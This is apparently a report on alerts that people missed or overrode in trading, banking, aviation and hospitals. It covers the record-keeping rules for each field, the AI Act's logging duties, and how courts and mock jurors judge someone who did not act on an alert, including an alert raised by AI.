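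In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms it examined, but some had not clearly recorded who was responsible for them. At some firms, a few people had to investigate a large volume of market-abuse alerts. According to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*, EU regulators checked pre-trade controls in 2024 to follow up on the crash of May 2022. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), then published a briefing to make national supervision more consistent. The briefing is not binding, so RTS 6 still sets the legal standard.

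### Knight Capital's 97 emails

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital received a warning before a software failure that cost it more than $460 million. The warning was less obvious than those at Citigroup, which were all designed as alerts.

According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, a technician installing new software to handle customers' orders did not copy it to one of eight servers. When the market opened, orders meant for the new software reactivated an old program called Power Peg that was still on that server. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

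Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent 97 emails to a group of Knight's staff. The emails referred to the order router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had time to investigate. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

No one used the emails to diagnose the problem after the market opened either. Staff tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those as well. The emails might have prevented that mistake, because they included the name of the program at fault. Knight's main tool for monitoring its positions was no substitute for the emails, because it raised no automatic alerts and someone had to watch its screen.

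The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls and procedures, in its first case under the market access rule. It treated the emails as a missed opportunity to catch the fault.

An employee who left those emails unread has a good defence. Knight had not told anyone to respond to them, and the 97 messages are much easier to spot in hindsight. A brokerage's computers may send thousands of routine error messages, too many to investigate before the market opens. The firm has a weaker defence, because it decided which messages its systems sent, who received them and whether anyone had to read them.

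A reasonable test is whether a competent person assigned to read the message could have recognised the danger in time to act, however the message was labelled. Citigroup's 284 alerts clearly pass because each reported an unusually large order and together they pointed to a single trader. Knight's emails probably pass too, but only because the firm was changing the software they concerned. An engineer who knew about the installation had good reason to ask why an error referred to a program that Knight had stopped using years earlier.

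The test also applies to messages that a firm's filter hides. Citigroup could not excuse its risk team's slow response by saying the team never saw 226 of the alerts, just as Merrill could not excuse itself by saying nobody had opened its low-scoring groups. The practical remedy for Knight required only one engineer, assigned to read error messages whenever the firm installed new software and given the authority to delay the launch.

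## What record should be kept of an alert and the response to it?

A good record shows when the system raised the alert, when the operator saw it and what the operator did. Software can log almost all of this. If the operator declined the alert, the record should also give a reason that a colleague can check, which software can't log.

Regulators disagree about whether anyone should have to write the reason down. In 2025, American regulators told banks that they don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). From July 2027, EU law will require banks to keep records of such decisions for years.

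### What software can log

Software can record when it raised an alert, when the alert appeared on a screen, and who opened and closed it. It can also record its own version number and the threshold that triggered the alert.

The log needs to record both when the system raised an alert and when it showed the alert to staff, because hours may pass in between. In the Saudi sepsis trial, a doctor might not open the patient's file for hours, and Citigroup's filter hid most alerts about suspended orders from the risk team. If a log gave only the time the system raised each alert, these doctors and risk staff would appear to have ignored alerts they had not seen.

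The log should also record what the operator saw on screen. An investigator who recalculated Citigroup's order with correct prices would get $444 billion, not the reassuring figure the trader saw after the price feed failed.

Software records little of what people do away from the screen. In the invented sepsis case, the log would show the nurse's twenty-five-minute delay but not that a patient had fallen. Unless she or a colleague wrote that down, the delay would look like neglect. An opened alert is also weak evidence that anyone read it, since a person can click on a message and be called away before reading it.

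### A record of an alert rightly declined

Suppose a bank's software flags a customer who received many small payments and sent nearly all the money abroad the same day. An analyst finds an ordinary explanation and closes the alert. This invented record would be enough:

| Item | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | 3 March 2026, 06:00 | Software |
| Shown in the analyst's queue | 3 March, 06:01 | Software |
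| Opened | 5 March, 10:12, by R. Osei | Software |
| Closed | 5 March, 10:31, by R. Osei | Software |
| Rule | "Rapid movement of funds", version 3.2, threshold $15,000 | Software |
| Data shown | 38 payments in, total $21,280; one payment out, $21,000, to a company in Portugal | Software |
| Decision | Closed without opening a case | Analyst |
| Reason | "Customer teaches pottery. The 38 payments of $560 match the price of her spring course. The payment out matches a kiln supplier's invoice in her loan file." | Analyst |
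| When to look again | "If she sends more money abroad this spring without an invoice." | Analyst |

Writing the reason takes a minute or two. A colleague can check it against the loan file, which would be impossible if the analyst had written only "no suspicious activity". If the customer later turned out to be laundering money, the record would show what the analyst knew on 5 March.

### Must a bank explain why it did not file?

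In October 2025, FinCEN and four other American agencies said that financial institutions are neither required nor expected to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). If an institution chooses to document the decision, a short statement will be enough in most cases, though a complex investigation may call for more. This also applies to brokers, casinos and other businesses that have to file SARs.

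In 2006, FinCEN had encouraged institutions to document these decisions, but it had never required documentation. Over time, banks came to feel that examiners expected more and more of it. Treasury Under Secretary John Hurley acknowledged their complaint in September 2025, calling the expected documentation "increasingly onerous". In *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain't Exactly Clear*, a commentary for banks, Compliance Alliance similarly complains of "mountains of documentation" and second-guessing by examiners that often seem to have little to do with stopping crime.

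Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN And Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs On Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) notes that many institutions may continue to document these decisions, partly because a regulator could later challenge one. A note written at the time would then show the bank's reasoning. The law firm also thinks the guidance supports banks that choose to be more selective about what they write.

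The agencies and the lawyers both accept that a short statement is usually enough. The guidance did not change the duty to report suspicious activity, so a bank can still be held responsible for failing to file a required SAR. The bank also needs some record for its own checks. If a second analyst re-examines a sample of closed alerts and finds a mistake, the bank will want to know whether the first analyst missed a document or misunderstood it.

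The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation takes the opposite position. From 10 July 2027, banks must record each assessment of a possibly suspicious transaction, including the information they considered and the result, whether or not they report the transaction. Read literally, this covers even an alert that an analyst closes in five minutes, although the regulation sets no minimum length for the record.

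Under the European rule, banks must keep the record until five years after the customer leaves. If a bank wrongly suspected a customer in 2028 and she closed her account in 2040, it would have to keep the record until 2045. The bank is not allowed to tell her that it assessed her transactions, so she could not correct a mistake in the record. American banks can avoid this problem by writing less.

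The American approach is better for the many alerts that a first look can settle, provided the software keeps its own log. The European approach is better once an investigator has opened a case, because cases are far fewer and each involves more judgment. American rules may loosen further. FinCEN's *Key Changes Program NPRM* (2026) describes its proposed reform as a move away from "check-the-box" work, but Haque's *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (2026) reports that in October 2026 people were still debating whether the reform would make supervision smarter or weaker.

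### How aviation records a resolution advisory

A pilot has no time to write a reason during a resolution advisory (RA), so the explanation has to come after the flight. In the United States, the aircraft's operating company must notify the NTSB immediately if the aircraft was on an instrument flight plan and following the RA was necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision. European rules require crews to report RAs, normally within 72 hours.

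The American rule requires a difficult judgment, because pilots often can't tell whether they would have collided without the RA. The European rule avoids this problem and adds little work, since RAs are rare. At the European rate of one RA for every 7,000 flight hours, an airline with 100 aircraft that each fly 3,500 hours a year would report about 50 RAs a year.

As well as using pilots' reports, airlines can download data from an aircraft's recorders after a flight and look for unusual events. European law requires this practice, called flight-data monitoring, for aeroplanes above 27 tonnes. The data can show whether the pilots responded to a resolution advisory (RA) within five seconds and reached the right vertical speed.

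IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) recommends that airlines combine flight data with crew reports. An analyst who finds an RA in the flight data checks whether the crew reported it. If they did, the safety manager can approach them and, where necessary, go through an animation of the flight with both pilots and a training captain. The review is meant to help the pilots learn, and the guidance suggests simulator training if they need it.

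If the crew did not report the RA, the airline typically protects their identity, so the chief pilot does not automatically learn who was flying. Only a "gatekeeper", whom the airline trusts with the names, may contact the crew and ask for a report. If they still do not file one, the gatekeeper debriefs them, so a pilot can't hide an RA by staying silent.

The law also limits the use of these data against crews. European rules require flight-data monitoring to be non-punitive and to protect the source of the data. An employer generally may not punish someone on the basis of their own occurrence report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. In the United States, the FAA may not use data from an approved monitoring programme to take enforcement action against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

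These rules protect information from particular sources but do not excuse the conduct itself, so a regulator that learned of a dangerous manoeuvre from air traffic radar might still be able to act. The protection is still worth having because only the pilot can explain why a response was late, even when the flight data show that it was. If pilots expected a reprimand, many would say as little as possible, and the airline might never learn that a pilot had misunderstood the display.

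Hospitals could copy this arrangement. Reports on how quickly nurses pass on alerts, like those in the Saudi trial, help managers find understaffed wards. But if managers also use the reports for discipline, nurses may click sooner just to improve their figures.

### Audit trails in hospital records

Electronic health records keep a log of their own use, called an audit trail. *How to Limit Liability Risk Through Thoughtful Interaction With EHR*, from the malpractice insurer Curi, says that many systems log when someone opened a record, how long they spent on a page, and when they added, deleted or signed a note. Some log every keystroke. American federal rules require logs that show who viewed or changed a patient's information, according to *Audit Trail Use in Medical Negligence Cases*, a law firm's guide.

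Those rules exist mainly to protect patients' privacy, but the same data can also show what happened after an alert. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, Amroze, Field and colleagues used such data to identify what physicians did after opening alerts that did not interrupt their work. A hospital could do the same for sepsis alerts, and would learn more from whether the doctor then looked at the patient's blood tests than from whether the doctor clicked "acknowledge".

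David Troxel, medical director of another malpractice insurer, told I.M. Matters (2014) that overriding an alert may be appropriate in many situations, but that doctors may not know the system records the override.

JD Supra's *Plaintiffs Motion to Compel Production* describes a lawsuit in which a nurse said she had watched a mother's fetal heart monitor vigilantly throughout an eight-hour shift. The mother said she had seen the nurse only once or twice. According to the audit trail, the nurse had made most of her entries at the end of the shift. She testified that she had copied them from handwritten notes, which she then destroyed. The family asked for the audit trails of other patients she had been monitoring, and the court ordered the release of further audit trails.

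The nurse may have been telling the truth. A busy nurse can watch a monitor closely and type up the results later, and an audit trail shows only when she typed them. But the paper notes would have been her best evidence. Anyone who makes a late entry should record both the time of the event and the time of writing, and keep the original note.

A hospital can lose a case because of how it handles the audit trail. In *Prieto v. Rush University Medical Center*, a suit over the delivery of a baby, the two sides argued for two years over whether the hospital had produced the complete electronic record and its audit trail. The court then entered a judgment of liability against the defence as a sanction. *Sanctions against health system demonstrate that it's time to get serious* (2022) notes that this happened before either side had questioned witnesses under oath about the medical care. The judgment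 was therefore based on the handling of the records and is not evidence that the care was poor.

Other courts have ordered hospitals to hand over these logs. A New York appeals court required one hospital to produce 17 days of audit trail in a suit about a patient whose leg was amputated after a delayed diagnosis following foot surgery. ECRI's *Hospital Must Produce Electronic Audit Trail in Case Involving Postsurgical Ischemic Injury* (2019) summarises the decision.

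Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains that under English law a court may find a breach of duty if a clinician departs from an established protocol without explanation. Courts may also draw adverse inferences against a party that fails to preserve information under its control. So if a hospital's protocol requires a response to each sepsis alert, a doctor who chooses not to respond to one has good reason to write a sentence explaining why.

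Records can also protect staff. *Caution*, an article about how printed and electronic records differ, describes a patient who left an emergency department against medical advice after being warned that leaving could lead to paralysis. The printout the hospital gave the patient's lawyer omitted this. A hospital that keeps only printouts of its alerts could lose its best evidence in the same way.

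### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require logs from "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and biometric identification, and some systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it in its work.

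*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and follow its performance after it goes on the market. The Article does not list specific entries for most systems, but logs for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

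Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and *Article 26*, also from the European Commission, requires the same of deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months will sometimes be too short. Other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU governance rules must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

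These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original date, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes. The dates are now:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for the sensitive uses that the Act lists in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
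| Systems that are, or are safety components of, regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use on the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, even if already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A sepsis alert that counts as a medical device and needs outside certification would normally fall under the August 2028 date. A private hospital that installed one before then might never have to keep logs under the Act, unless someone significantly changed its design.

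Six months is a short time for a hospital to keep an alert log, because a family may need longer than that to learn that an alert sounded, and longer still to find a lawyer. A hospital would be wise to keep the log for as long as it keeps the patient's other records, if privacy law allows it.

The Act's logging rule also covers little of the human response. A system could log every alert without recording why a doctor declined one. Deployers have separate duties to arrange human oversight, and *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that an organisational chart is poor evidence of it. It recommends documenting who reviews the system's output, what that person may decide, what should make them intervene and where they escalate a problem, and keeping a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

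### What records cost

Writing even a brief reason takes time from other work. If the nurse in the earlier example spent one minute writing about each of her 100 alerts, she would lose 100 minutes that she could have used to check ten more patients. One or two of them would probably have had the condition.

Banks face the same problem on a larger scale. Spending five minutes writing up each of the 16 million alerts in the Bank Policy Institute's survey would have taken about 1.3 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 740 people. At one minute each, the work would have taken about 150 people a year.

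People who have to give too many reasons also start to repeat the same one, as the doctors in Medina often did with "will monitor". A bank analyst might likewise paste "activity consistent with customer profile" into 50 records a day, and managers who see those records may wrongly believe that someone has thought about each alert.

Fear of lawsuits can make records longer and less useful. A doctor who writes mainly for a future lawyer may list every possible danger, and the nurse on the next shift has to search the note for the one that matters. It is better to write for the colleague who takes over, because they need the same facts as an investigator: what the doctor found and decided, and when someone should check again.

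The most serious risk is that people will stop reporting. A nurse who expects her note about a missed alert to end up in a disciplinary file may write nothing. The software would still log the delay, but the hospital would not learn that she had been alone on the ward. This is a strong reason to keep safety reports separate from discipline, as airlines try to do.

### Which alerts need a written reason?

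An organisation should ask for a written reason when a wrong decision could do serious harm and the log alone would not explain the choice. It should ask for much less when alerts are frequent and mostly false. For the alerts in earlier sections, that suggests the following:

| Response | What to add to the automatic log |
|---|---|
| A pilot does not follow an RA | A report after landing, and a debriefing |
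| A controller sees that a conflict alert is harmless | Nothing |
| A doctor examines a patient and rules out sepsis | One sentence on the findings and when to check again |
| A doctor overrides a drug alert that warns of grave harm | A reason specific to the patient |
| A doctor overrides a minor drug alert | Nothing, and the hospital should consider removing the alert |
| A bank analyst closes a simple alert | A short reason, or a code if a colleague re-checks a sample |
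| A bank investigates a case and files no SAR | A short statement of the facts and the decision |
| A trading firm releases an order from a hard block | The reason and the name of the person who authorised it |

In an emergency, the operator should act first and write the note afterwards. The software has already saved the times, so a note written an hour later loses little as long as it accurately states when it was written.

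The form should not make declining an alert much harder than accepting it. If a doctor must type a paragraph to reject a sepsis alert but can order antibiotics with one click, some patients will get antibiotics because the doctor was in a hurry. For decisions with serious risks on both sides, the software should ask for one sentence either way. The hospital could then examine the harm from both false alerts that staff acted on and true alerts that they declined.

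## How do courts and juries judge someone who did not act on an alert?

A person who ignored an alert is not automatically liable for the harm that followed. The injured person usually has to prove that a reasonably careful operator would have responded, and that responding would have prevented the harm. An alert helps prove the first point, because an operator can't easily deny knowing about a danger after being alerted to it. In experiments, mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly for missing a brain bleed if AI had flagged it.

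Judges have decided few cases about ignored alerts. Most malpractice claims settle, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, and some defendants concede, as the US government did over the Washington collision.

### The four parts of a negligence claim

A negligence claim has four parts: duty, breach, causation and damage. *Medical Malpractice* (2025), a Massachusetts jury instruction, requires a patient to show that each part is more likely true than not. Suppose the patient in the invented sepsis case dies, and his family sues over the forty minutes between the alert and the nurse's call.

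Duty is easy to establish, since nurses and hospitals owe care to their patients. Breach means falling below the standard of care. In England, a clinician generally meets that standard by following a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts. As Berz explains, that opinion must also have a logical basis. A nurse therefore could not defend ignoring sepsis alerts simply by showing that many other nurses ignore them.

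The family would argue differently about the two parts of the delay. For the first twenty-five minutes, the nurse had not seen the alert and was with a patient who had fallen, so the better claim is against the hospital for leaving her without cover. For the last fifteen minutes, she knew about the alert and hesitated.

Some places make breach harder to prove. In Georgia, patients who sue over certain emergency care in hospitals must prove gross negligence by "clear and convincing evidence", according to Stein (2013). A slow response to an alert could therefore lead to liability on an ordinary ward but not in an emergency department.

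Causation is often the hardest part to prove. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients like this one die with prompt treatment, and 40 die after the delay. Ten of those 40 deaths are due to the delay, so the chance that it caused this particular death is 25%. The family would lose under the ordinary "more likely than not" standard, even if the nurse was plainly careless. To win on statistics alone, they would need evidence that the delay more than doubled the death rate. If only the last fifteen minutes of the delay were negligent, they would have to show that those fifteen minutes caused the death.

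Claimants have to prove less in some American states than in England. In Louisiana, a family suing over a death has to prove only that the patient had a chance of survival and lost it because of the negligence. A family could therefore win in Louisiana with evidence that would not be enough in England.

The last part is damage. If the patient had recovered fully, the family would have little or nothing to claim, however long the nurse had waited.

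### Does missing an internal deadline prove negligence?

Missing an internal deadline is evidence of negligence, but usually not proof. American courts generally let juries consider a hospital's own policies without treating them as the legal standard. In England, a clinician who departs from a protocol needs to give a reason. Having to hold up a patient who had fallen is a good reason for missing a fifteen-minute limit, but believing that the alerts are usually wrong is a much weaker one if the policy required a check anyway.

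It is sensible not to treat every breach of a policy as proof of negligence. Otherwise, a hospital that set a fifteen-minute limit would take on more legal risk than one that wrote only "promptly", and hospitals would start writing vague policies. But a limit that staff miss every day hurts the hospital's case, because managers must have either known it was unrealistic or failed to check.

A doctor's order for a particular patient carries more weight than a general policy, as a case from Louisiana illustrates.

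### The monitor that staff switched off

The Louisiana Court of Appeal's *Odom v. State of Louisiana* (1999) concerns a severely disabled fifteen-year-old who lived in a state centre and breathed through a tube in his neck. His doctors had ordered that his breathing and heart rate monitor stay on at all times. The alarm sounded often, sometimes for no reason and sometimes because the boy held his breath to get the nurses' attention. The nurses became "aggravated" and would turn it off.

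In August 1994, a care worker found him with the tube out of his neck. He died that evening. Nobody had heard an alarm, although one worker testified that the monitor's lights were on. An engineer from the manufacturer later tested the monitor and found that it worked.

The trial judge thought the evidence so strong that he decided liability himself and left only the damages to the jury. The appeal court agreed and held the centre responsible for its nurses' failure to follow the doctors' orders. The family received about $174,000.

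The centre had introduced a daily checklist to make sure staff kept the monitor on. After the boy died, the completed checklists were missing, and the trial judge held this against the centre. The introduction of the checklist was also evidence that managers knew staff were switching the monitor off, which made the false alarms a poor excuse. The centre could have asked a doctor to review the alarm limits, or found another way for the boy to call for attention.

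The case is about disabling a monitor, which is worse than responding slowly to an alarm, because a nurse who responds after ten minutes may still discover that the alarm is real.

### The doctor who blamed the oximeter

In 2008, a doctor in Georgia sedated a woman for an injection in her back. A pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, sounded an alarm. According to Relias Media, the doctor insisted the device was malfunctioning and refused to let staff turn the patient over and resuscitate her. He sent for a second oximeter, which also read zero, but he continued the procedure. It ended 18 minutes after it began. The patient suffered severe brain damage and died six years later.

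It was not unreasonable for the doctor to suspect a faulty sensor, and asking for a second device was a good way to check. But once the second device gave the same reading, he lost his best reason for rejecting the alarm.

A jury awarded almost $22 million, assigning 50% of the fault to the doctor, 30% to the surgery centre and 20% to a related company. In 2018, Georgia's Supreme Court overturned the award and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly let the jury consider ordinary negligence as well as medical malpractice (Justia, *Southeastern Pain Specialists, P.C. v. Brown*). The plaintiffs had argued that jurors would be familiar with oximeters because drugstores sell them (ECRI, 2018). The Supreme Court called the malpractice case "very strong" but held that an inadequate response to the oximeter readings was a matter of professional judgment.

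In a malpractice claim about a clinical alert, jurors normally need to hear from an expert about what a competent doctor would have done, even if they think it obvious that a doctor should act when an alarm sounds. This gives the defence a chance to explain how often such alarms are false.

### Does an alert prove what the operator knew?

People can be negligent about a danger they knew of or should have known of. An alert that someone read and overrode is good evidence of actual knowledge. If the alert went unread, the question is whether a careful person would have read it.

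The leading American case is *Happel v. Wal-Mart*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2002. Heidi Happel had told her pharmacy about six times that she was allergic to aspirin and similar drugs. In 1993, her doctor prescribed Toradol, a painkiller that people with this allergy must not take. The pharmacy's software was designed to halt such a prescription until the pharmacist entered a code. The pharmacy manager testified that the pharmacist must have overridden the system, and agreed that doing so without calling the doctor would fall below the standard of care. Happel had a severe allergic reaction within an hour of taking the drug.

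Wal-Mart argued that warning patients was the doctor's job. The court held that a pharmacy must warn the doctor or the patient when it knows about both the allergy and the danger. It then sent the case back for trial on whether Wal-Mart had breached that duty and caused the injuries.

Wal-Mart also argued that a duty based on knowledge would encourage pharmacies to stop asking about allergies. The court replied that customers who answer rely on the pharmacy to use the information. This reply is persuasive where the organisation has asked for information, but it does not fully remove the incentive to stop asking. National Law Review's *Learned Intermediary Doctrine Protects Pharmacy from Liability for Failure to Warn* describes a later Illinois decision that treated *Happel* as a case about actual knowledge. A pharmacy with no allergy software might therefore have a narrower duty than one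 with good software and careless staff. Courts can reduce that advantage by asking whether a careful pharmacy would have had the software.

*Ignore Computer Alerts at Your Peril?* (Pharmacy Times, 2013) describes another American case, in which pharmacy software displayed an alert to contact the prescriber before dispensing two drugs together. Staff did not make contact, and the patient took both drugs for several months before dying of a heart attack. The judge refused to dismiss his widow's claim, but she still had to prove that the combination had killed him and that a call would have changed the prescription.

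### What does it cost to check an alert?

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for deciding whether someone should have taken a precaution. The case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, involved a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. If *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss, failing to take the precaution is negligent when:

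*B* < *P* × *L*

English courts weigh similar factors but do not use the formula as a legal test, and Berz treats it only as an aid to reasoning.

Take the earlier example of a hospital where 14% of alerts are true and each takes ten minutes to check. Suppose that a nurse's time costs $60 an hour, and that a prompt check prevents a $500,000 injury in one of every hundred true cases. For a single alert:

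- *B* = $10
- *P* = 0.14 × 0.01 = 0.0014
- *P* × *L* = $700

The expected loss is seventy times the cost of the check, so ignoring the alert looks clearly negligent.

But the nurse in that example gets 100 alerts in a twelve-hour shift. If other care takes half her time, she can check only 36. To check another, she has to leave a patient who needs her, so the burden is the risk to that patient rather than $10 of wages. If leaving someone who has just fallen carries a one in 400 chance of a $500,000 injury, the burden is $1,250, and staying is the careful choice even though the alert might be true.

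The hospital can't use the same defence. A second nurse would cost $720 for the shift and could check the other 64 alerts, which carry a combined expected loss of $44,800. The hospital could also raise the threshold or remove the least useful alerts. All of these figures are invented, but for a wide range of figures, a nurse may be reasonable to leave an alert unchecked while the hospital is negligent for putting her in that position.

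A jury that hears about only one alert may never see this. With hindsight, the true alert stands out and the ten minutes needed to check it seem trivial. The nurse's lawyer would need the log of the whole shift, which would help the nurse but hurt the hospital.

The number of alerts also affects how widely *Happel* applies. The Illinois court called the burden of giving a warning "extremely small" because it required only a phone call. The pharmacist had needed to make such calls about allergies once or twice a month. The same reasoning would be much weaker for a pharmacist who received fifty alerts a day, most of them unimportant.

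The burden of responding can also be small, even on a busy night. Once the hypothetical nurse had read the sepsis alert, calling the doctor would have taken her about a minute. Her fifteen minutes of hesitation are therefore harder to defend than the twenty-five minutes she spent with the other patient.

### How do mock jurors treat a missed AI flag?

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how an AI alert affects jurors. They had 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and randomly varied what they told participants about AI. Participants then answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (quoted in Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*).

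AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who answered no, and so sided with the patient:

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
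| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When AI flagged an abnormality that the radiologist had missed, the share of participants who sided against the radiologist rose by about 17 percentage points for a brain bleed and 14 for cancer. When AI had missed the abnormality too, that share did not fall significantly unless participants also learned how rarely the AI missed things.

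Telling participants that half of the flags were false removed the penalty for the brain bleed. For the cancer, it lowered the share by less than six percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 136 people in each group.

The leniency in the brain-bleed case is a little odd, because if half of the flags are false, the other half are real bleeds, and that is a strong reason to look at the scan again. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learn that it makes mistakes. The leniency may have been a reaction to learning that AI is imperfect more than to the actual error rate.

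A follow-up study published in March 2026, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected participants' judgments. All 282 participants read that AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed and that the radiologist had disagreed. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient. That fell to 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had first read the scan without AI, then again with the flag.

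The second figure is close to the 56% in the earlier study for a radiologist who used no AI. But the experiment changed both the number of readings and whether the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the flag, so its results don't show whether a second look at the flagged scan would protect radiologists equally well. The study also didn't test whether double reading finds more bleeds. A hospital that adopted it only for its effect on jurors would take up radiologists' time without necessarily helping patients.

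Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, told Penn State that the legal risk discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Patients then bear the cost of unnecessary scans and tests.

### Does it matter what the AI recommended?

Rejecting an alert may be riskier when it recommends ordinary care than when it recommends something unusual. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. They then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

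These were the Americans' average ratings, arranged by the dose the patient received:

| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support added about 0.4 points for either dose. The doctor who rejected standard advice scored lowest, having gone against both the AI and normal practice. German doctors also rated that decision lower than accepting the standard advice (5.31 against 6.03). Their views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by judges.

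The American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), a survey of 2,000 adults. The effect is modest, though, since even the lowest-rated doctor scored above the midpoint of the scale.

### What these experiments leave out

The participants in these studies read a short account and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear from witnesses and opposing experts and deliberate together. In a real trial, the patient's lawyer could point out that a 50% false rate also means a 50% chance of a brain bleed, an argument the participants did not hear.

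The studies also leave out much of a negligence claim. The American and German participants were told that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, so their answers don't show how hard it is to prove causation. None of the participants awarded damages. Because most cases settle, these opinions may affect real outcomes mainly through lawyers' predictions of what a jury would do.

The radiologist in Bernstein's scenarios also had only one flag to consider, and no participant was told about someone like a nurse with 100 alerts and time for 36. The results are useful evidence that a correct AI flag can hurt a defendant's case, but we can't reliably estimate from them how much it would hurt the case of an operator overwhelmed by false alerts.

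### The bank that did not read its risk scores

The ignored warning most like a modern AI alert comes from banking. In May 2009, thieves used an employee's login details to take money from the account of Patco, a small building company in Maine. The bank's software scored every payment from 0 to 1,000 and treated anything above 750 as high-risk. The first fraudulent withdrawal scored 790, while Patco's normal payments generally scored between 10 and 214. According to the First Circuit's opinion in *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the bank let this withdrawal and five more through over seven days. It could have reviewed the high-risk payments and phoned the customer, but did neither. The bank later blocked or recovered some of the money, but Patco lost about $345,000.

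A high score was supposed to make the customer answer security questions. But the bank had set the system to ask those questions for every payment over $1, so a score of 790 led to no extra check. The judges thought that asking so often had also increased the risk of fraud, according to *Revived suit over bank security measures potentially opens door to more cases* (2012), an account by Bernstein Shur, the law firm that represented Patco.

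The trial court had ruled for the bank because its security met regulators' guidance, as BankersOnline notes. The appeal court reversed that ruling, partly because nobody had monitored the flagged payments. It applied not negligence law but a commercial statute, under which the test was whether the bank's security was "commercially reasonable". It also left open what Patco itself should have done.

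### How much settled law is there?

Very little case law addresses failures to act on automated alerts. Of the five cases above, only the Louisiana decision upheld a finding of liability. The two pharmacy decisions and the bank decision allowed claims to continue, and the Georgia court ordered a new trial. The medical cases involved monitors or fixed rules, not software that learns from data. Suits against OpenAI may eventually clarify what a company is legally considered to know once its software has flagged a user.

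Berz proposes that doctors in England should have a duty to follow a medical AI tool's recommendation only if the tool is lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand why it gave that recommendation. A doctor who departs from such advice could still justify the decision.

These conditions suit a duty to follow advice, but they are too strict for a duty to check the patient, since walking to the bedside takes little effort and may reveal why the software raised the alert.

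### When the hospital or the maker pays

An injured patient will often sue the organisation, which usually has more money than the operator and may be more at fault. A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence, as the Louisiana centre was. It can also be negligent itself if it installs software without testing it on its own patients or ignores evidence that the alert threshold is wrong.

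A hospital's contract with a software company can determine which of them ends up paying. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), law professor Michelle Mello advises hospitals to negotiate terms that make developers carry a fair share of liability and to watch for disclaimers that shift it to users. The contract does not normally stop a patient from suing the hospital, so the hospital may have to pay first and then try to recover the money from the developer.

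In the European Union, patients will soon have a stronger claim against software makers. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, expressly covers software that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Patients will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Courts may presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence.

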